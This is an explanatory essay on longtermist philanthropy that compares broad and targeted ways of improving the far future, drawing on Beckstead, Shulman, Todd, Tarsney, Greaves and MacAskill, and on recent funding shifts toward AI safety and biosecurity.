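In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, took the starker view that the future depended on a pass-or-fail test of whether people would build a safe self-improving AI before some other event made that impossible. Beckstead replied that AI's priority as a cause depended on "messy details", such as how well humanity would respond without extra help, how much extra work would improve the response, and what else the money could achieve.

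Muehlhauser argues that present actions affect the far future through AI, but many kinds of action can affect AI. Wars and bad institutions may influence who builds it and how carefully. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that war, climate change and poverty could increase existential risk by weakening cooperation and encouraging hasty decisions. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) argues more generally that reducing catastrophic risks depends on groups of people working better together.

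Beckstead's 2017 account of AI risk fits this reply. He worried that powerful AI might be difficult to control just when companies and states feared what their rivals would do with it. Trust between those rivals would help, and broad work might increase it. But he recommended something much more targeted, a specific plan for the arrival of powerful AI that the main companies and states could all accept.

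Yudkowsky also used a fairly broad method for a targeted purpose. He put some of his effort into the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught people to reason better, because he had found that a shortage of good reasoners was limiting work on existential risk. He said the center's leaders were pursuing that purpose deliberately.

Timing may be a stronger reason to favour targeted work than the route by which it affects the future. A child who starts school this year will not be running a laboratory or a ministry for at least 20 years. If superintelligent AI arrives before then, better schooling can affect its development only slightly, while a safety technique or an agreement between governments might be ready in time. A short deadline rules out slow work more than broad work, though, because training today's officials is also broad and would be quick enough.

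### Whether specific problems can be foreseen

The case for targeted work depends on people being able to foresee specific problems, which defenders of broad work doubt. In support of that doubt, Weiler and her co-authors cited Philip Tetlock's finding that experts often predicted political and economic events less accurately than simple rules did. Some experts forecast remarkably well, and people can learn the skill through training and experience. But people forecasting existential catastrophes have no past cases to learn from and get little feedback on their forecasts.

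People can also identify the right technology and badly misjudge how soon it will arrive. Wiblin and colleagues cite two examples from Ord's book. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and four years later he was overseeing the first nuclear reactor. Wilbur Wright predicted that powered flight was at least 50 years away, then achieved it two years later. Both men understood the technology as well as anyone alive, but anyone who had relied on their forecasts would have put off preparing for it.

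Knowing when powerful AI will arrive would not be enough to determine whether it will cause a catastrophe or which safety work would prevent one. Beckstead's rule requires some confidence about both. In 2017 he guessed that very powerful AI would probably take longer than a couple of decades to arrive, though he thought an earlier arrival was likely enough to prepare for. A donor who agreed with him could have been right to choose AI and still have funded research that would take too long to finish.

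## How the distinction has guided choices of causes, grants and careers

Beckstead had a chance to apply his distinction in 2013, when an anonymous philanthropist asked him and the researcher Carl Shulman what they would do if money were no constraint. They published their answer that November in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy* (Beckstead and Shulman 2013). They would set up something like a large foundation and judge its work mainly by its very long-run effects.

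### Five causes for a philanthropist

They named five causes to investigate first. Running roughly from the broad end of the spectrum to the targeted end, these were:

- philanthropic infrastructure, meaning organisations that help people do good in any cause, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell;
- immigration reform, meaning looser restrictions in rich countries with strong political institutions;
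- research integrity, meaning better scientific practice and easier ways for outsiders to learn what a field knows;
- better methods of forecasting;
- specific threats of human extinction, such as asteroids, nuclear winter and dangerous new technologies.

Only the last is clearly targeted, and even it includes work that would help in several disasters, such as finding ways to turn cellulose into food.

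Beckstead and Shulman expected the far future to depend on how well humanity handled the main challenges of the next hundred years or so, but they would not rely on very specific predictions. They therefore leaned towards improving general capacities, such as forecasting and workers' productivity, which would help with whichever challenges arrived.

Among general improvements, they especially valued better forecasting and getting scientific knowledge to policymakers, because these help disproportionately with global challenges. In research, they cared less about speeding up science than about how much policymakers understood at any given stage of scientific progress. This follows Beckstead's view that changing the world's trajectory matters more than moving along it faster.

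Crowding counted in favour of the targeted cause. Leaving aside climate change, catastrophic risks received about 0.1 per cent of foundation spending.

The list was more a plan for learning than a ranking, since Beckstead and Shulman wanted to make early grants mainly to find out how the causes compared. In the online discussion, Shulman applied the same standard to GiveWell and its partner foundation, Good Ventures. He doubted that they would learn nearly as much by raising a malaria charity's funding from $15 million to $20 million as by spending the extra $5 million directly on gathering information.

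GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, had made a different case for broad benefits on its blog that May. He argued that donors should give weight to "flow-through effects", his term for ripple effects, even though nobody could measure them well. He thought that helping people in one way tends to empower them in others, and that more capable and prosperous people had, on balance, made the world better in unplanned ways. On this view, a donor can do a good deal for the future by improving health and incomes now.

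Shulman was more sceptical that the best way to improve health in the short run would also be close to the best way to improve the long run. He and Beckstead suspected that health and income gains were cheaper to achieve in poor countries, but that considering the long run reduced the advantage of this work over work on economic output or the quality of institutions. Karnofsky's argument gives a reason to count ripple effects, but it does not show that the projects with the largest measured benefits also have the best ripple effects.

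### Acting now or preparing to act

By 2020 some longtermists were asking whether they should spend their resources soon. In a conversation that Koehler and colleagues published that year, Benjamin Todd divided longtermists by when they expect the most influential moments and whether they think anyone can identify those moments in advance.

| Kind of longtermism | View of the most influential moments | What it recommends |
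|---|---|---|
| Patient | No more likely in the next few decades than later | Research on priorities, building movements, saving money, gaining skills |
| Broad urgent | Coming soon, but hard to identify | Reducing general risk factors, such as conflict between great powers |
| Targeted urgent, on existential risk | Coming soon, and mostly possible catastrophes | AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear security, extreme climate change |
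| Targeted urgent, on other trajectory changes | Coming soon, and mostly choices about how good the future will be | Shaping how people design AI and which values it entrenches |

Beckstead's spectrum doesn't address when to act. Someone who can't tell which danger matters most could take the broad view and spend money now on keeping the peace, or take the patient view and invest it for people who will know more. Todd thought people confused these two views more often than any others. EA Librarian's *What are the different types of longtermisms?* may be an example, since it lists building effective altruism as broad work, whereas Todd treated building movements as an investment typical of the patient view.

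Koehler objected that broad urgent longtermism looked unstable, since people who don't know what the crucial moments are seem to have a reason to wait. Todd agreed that such ignorance is a reason for patience, but he thought acting now could still be urgent if a great deal was at stake and people had some power to affect it.

The practical difference depends on how soon the crucial period is. Todd cited a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which a donor who thinks the next hundred years are unusually influential gives away a couple of per cent of a fund each year, perhaps one percentage point more than a patient donor. A donor who thinks the next decade is unusually influential gives about 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, a doctorate makes sense if the crucial moment is decades away but very little sense if it is next year.

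Todd wrote in a separate post that even patient longtermists would spend something on today's most pressing problems, and that they usually chose AI safety and other work on existential risk. He added that most people gave some credence to both the patient and the urgent view. He was most drawn to targeted work on existential risk, and second most to the patient view.

Todd doubted that anyone could plausibly be both patient and targeted, because it is hard to predict which specific problems will matter in the distant future. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, suggest a case that may fit. A reformer could adopt a detailed ideal of a just society and work towards it over many generations. The broad alternative is to make institutions better at improving themselves by letting them experiment and learn, without deciding in advance where they should end up.

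### How many ways there are to improve the future

Greaves and Tarsney ask how wide a range of work the argument for longtermism supports, and distinguish a minimal version from an expansive one. Minimal longtermism holds that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should see it as extremely important to direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism holds that there are many ways to improve the far future greatly, that the far future matters most in nearly every decision, and that this would remain true even if society devoted more than half of world output to it.

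Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument supports only the minimal version. This favours targeted work, but it doesn't exclude broad work, because many general improvements reduce existential risk indirectly. Better education, for instance, could produce voters who demand better policies on pandemics. Greaves and Tarsney are also convinced by an estimate from the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of bringing every country's health system up to minimum international standards. The estimate implies that, through the lower risk of extinction alone, this would probably save more expected lives per dollar than distributing bed nets.

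The main difficulty with such indirect work is crowding. Most of it clearly benefits people alive today, so governments and charities already do a lot of it. Greaves and Tarsney make exceptions for long-term forecasting, which few people fund, and for health systems in poor countries. Their reasoning therefore supports forecasting, as does Beckstead and Shulman's.

They are much less sure about trying to improve moral values and political institutions permanently. People have tried to do this for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, and nothing obvious would keep an improvement in place.

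The balance could shift as targeted work receives more money. In one illustration, Greaves and Tarsney suppose that the world spends 0.001 per cent of its output on existential risk, and that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. If an extra dollar spent there now does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the best level of spending is about 0.25 per cent of world output, rising to about 71 per cent if it does 10,000 times as much good.

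They also describe a future in which highly focused projects quickly reach diminishing returns. Once those projects have enough money, the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, a sound economy and a well-educated population. In that case a donor should favour targeted work first and broad work later, even if the donor's view of the future's value stays the same.

Barrett and Schmidt are more optimistic about institutions. They argue that the case for longtermism is more robust for designing institutions than for choosing individual actions. Institutions have far more resources than individuals. The US federal government, for example, planned to spend about $6 trillion in 2022. Good institutions help with many kinds of problem, and they tend to last, partly because each generation builds on what it inherits.

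Some philosophical objections also apply less directly to institutions than to individuals. Many people find it fanatical to prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion people to saving a hundred for certain, even though the gamble saves a thousand in expectation. A single donor to a safety project may face odds of that kind, but a government has a much better chance of making a difference. It is also less troubling to demand impartiality and sacrifice from a government than from a parent.

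However, as Barrett and Schmidt acknowledge, the same objections may apply to individuals who try to reform institutions. A campaigner may have only a tiny chance of changing a government's policy, however much the government could then achieve. Their argument supports targeted reforms as well as broad ones, because a pandemic agency is as much an institution as an official who represents future generations.

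### Whether the effects last

Greaves and Tarsney doubt that institutional improvements persist, while Barrett and Schmidt emphasise how long institutions last. Much of this disagreement depends on the timescale, since constitutions can last for centuries but the argument for longtermism concerns periods thousands or millions of times longer.

Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models the difference explicitly. A project tries to put the world in a better state by the start of the far future, which Tarsney sets at 1,000 years from now. The improvement lasts until what he calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether the project succeeded. If a project prevents human extinction, its effect would be cancelled by a later extinction, or by the evolution of another intelligent species, because there would then be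 a civilisation whether or not humans had survived.

In a simple version, where the better state is worth the same amount every year, the expected value of the project is:

p × v ÷ r

Here p is how much the project raises the chance of reaching the better state, v is the extra value per year of being in it, and r is the expected number of nullifying events per year.

Suppose a political reform has a one-in-100 chance of making each year 1 per cent better. If a nullifying event occurs every 500 years on average, the reform is worth a twentieth of a good year. If one occurs every million years, it is worth 100 good years. A project that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 good years if a nullifying event occurs every 10 million years. With these invented figures, the reform can be 200 times less valuable than the extinction project or 10 times more valuable, depending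 only on how long the reform lasts.

A reform might have no lasting effect if a war or revolution reverses it. The same is true if another generation would have adopted it anyway, because the earlier campaigners then only brought it forward. Preventing extinction has an advantage here because extinction is so hard to reverse, although people who survive one danger can still die in the next.

Tarsney's fuller model assumes that humanity eventually settles other star systems, so the value at stake grows over time. It compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health. The 2023 version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* supposes that the money raises the chance of survival by only two in 100 trillion. Work on existential risk still has the higher expected value if nullifying events occur less often than about once every 7,400 years. Tarsney chose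 mostly cautious figures, but the result may still depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and some people refuse to base decisions on those.

The 2023 version adds that the model could also apply to moral values and political institutions, but that some work can be useful without creating a lasting state. If a society's values improve or worsen at random, with equal chances of each, then moving them one step in the right direction leaves them one step better, in expectation, at every later time, even though they keep changing. Advocates of education or moral persuasion could use this to reply to doubts about whether their effects last. The reply fails if values tend to drift back towards some usual level, because the improvement would then fade.

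### Where money and careers go now

In 2025 and 2026, two of effective altruism's most influential organisations moved further towards targeted work on AI. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go safely, where AGI means AI that can learn the wide range of tasks that people can. The organisation's reasons were that companies might plausibly develop AGI within a decade, that the risks were significant and that people had done fairly little to reduce them. This reasoning combines arguments from foresight, urgency and neglectedness.

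The organisation kept its older material on other causes online. According to *80,000 Hours pivots to AI*, a post by a wary newcomer, roughly 80 per cent of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI. Another critic complained that an organisation devoted to comparing causes was now treating the comparison as finished. Koehler replied that organisations have always needed some intermediate outcome to aim at in order to do good. That is a fair defence of specialising, but specialising makes the organisation's success depend more on having chosen the right outcome.

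80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts three problems nearly level at the top: losing control of advanced AI, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Conflict between great powers, the usual example of a broad concern, is in the next group, along with global health and climate change. The ranking gives heavy weight to neglectedness. The article estimates that about 1,000 people research how to align and control AI, and that only tens focus directly on preventing AI-enabled concentrations of power.

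Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has quickly expanded its targeted spending. The figures below come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and training or recruiting people for the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
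| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

Coefficient Giving still funds work outside AI. In July 2026 it announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*. The gift is about as large as Coefficient Giving's expected AI commitments for the year, although it may be a one-off. But GiveWell chooses charities mainly for how much they help people alive now, so the gift is weak evidence that Coefficient Giving favours broad work for the sake of the far future.

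AI also affects some of Coefficient Giving's choices in global health. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the funder's $10–30 million programme to help ensure that advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, particularly for people in low- and middle-income countries.

Growth on this scale weakens the argument from neglectedness, but not necessarily in proportion. Coefficient Giving is only one funder, and since 2024 the problem may have become more urgent or the available projects may have improved.

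### Better futures as well as longer ones

William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, thinks that longtermists should also do more to improve how well the future goes if humanity survives. In his 2025 Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests specific projects, many of them meant for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

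Some proposals are very targeted. Companies could train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Lawmakers could make ownership of resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and could give major new laws an expiry date so that a hasty decision about AI rights, for example, did not become permanent. Other proposals are much broader, such as better voting methods and using AI to improve people's reasoning.

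MacAskill gives a reason to value the broader proposals. He suggests that the value of the future may depend on the product of how well humanity meets several challenges, so that failing badly at one spoils success at the others. If there are three challenges and humanity achieves half of what is possible on each, the future has 12.5 per cent of its potential value. Raising one score to 60 per cent brings the total to 15 per cent, while raising all three brings it to 21.6 per cent. A project that improves all three scores can therefore do more than three times as much good as one that improves a single score by the same amount.

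He calls these ideas potential actions and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful. Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, makes a stronger objection. People have a fairly good idea where existential risks come from and know some ways to reduce them, but a surviving civilisation could develop in countless ways, and an action that improves some of these futures may make others worse. Manheim also sees little evidence that anyone knows how to guide a society over thousands of years.

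In the discussion that followed, Nick Laing pointed to the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and nuclear treaties as deliberate improvements that lasted. These examples show that people can change laws and norms for generations, which some sceptics doubt, but they can't show that such changes last for thousands of years. All of them also began with concrete reforms that helped people at the time.

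Derek Shiller replied that the past may be a poor guide because technology, especially AI, could help people design institutions that perpetuate themselves. If so, improvements could last much longer than before, but so could bad institutions, which would make the period when people set up those institutions unusually important. Another commenter imagined powerful AI agents that would pursue well-understood goals indefinitely. Manheim answered that giving AI such goals safely is the problem of AI alignment, which most people already count as work on existential risk.

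Work on AI governance is hard to place for similar reasons. A rule against AI-assisted coups counts as targeted under every version of Beckstead's distinction, since it aims at one danger in one kind of scenario. An agreement on who controls superintelligent AI concerns a single technology, so it counts as targeted under the test in his dissertation. But MacAskill thinks the body in control could grow into something like a world government. If he is right, the agreement would affect nearly every later problem, so it would count as broad under the test of whether work is useful in many scenarios.

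AI-assisted reasoning is easier to classify. MacAskill's examples include tools for checking facts, making forecasts and advising politicians. These serve the same purpose as the forecasting methods that Beckstead and Shulman recommended in 2013, and they could help with a pandemic or a war as well as with AI. Their uses are broad, even when a donor funds them because of AI. Like other broad work, they can also help people with bad aims, and tools that reason well may persuade people of falsehoods.

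MacAskill's reason for funding these tools now is more targeted. He wants to speed up their development and get governments to adopt them before the most important decisions of an intelligence explosion are made. A donor who expects slower progress could still support the tools for their general usefulness, but would have less reason to hurry.
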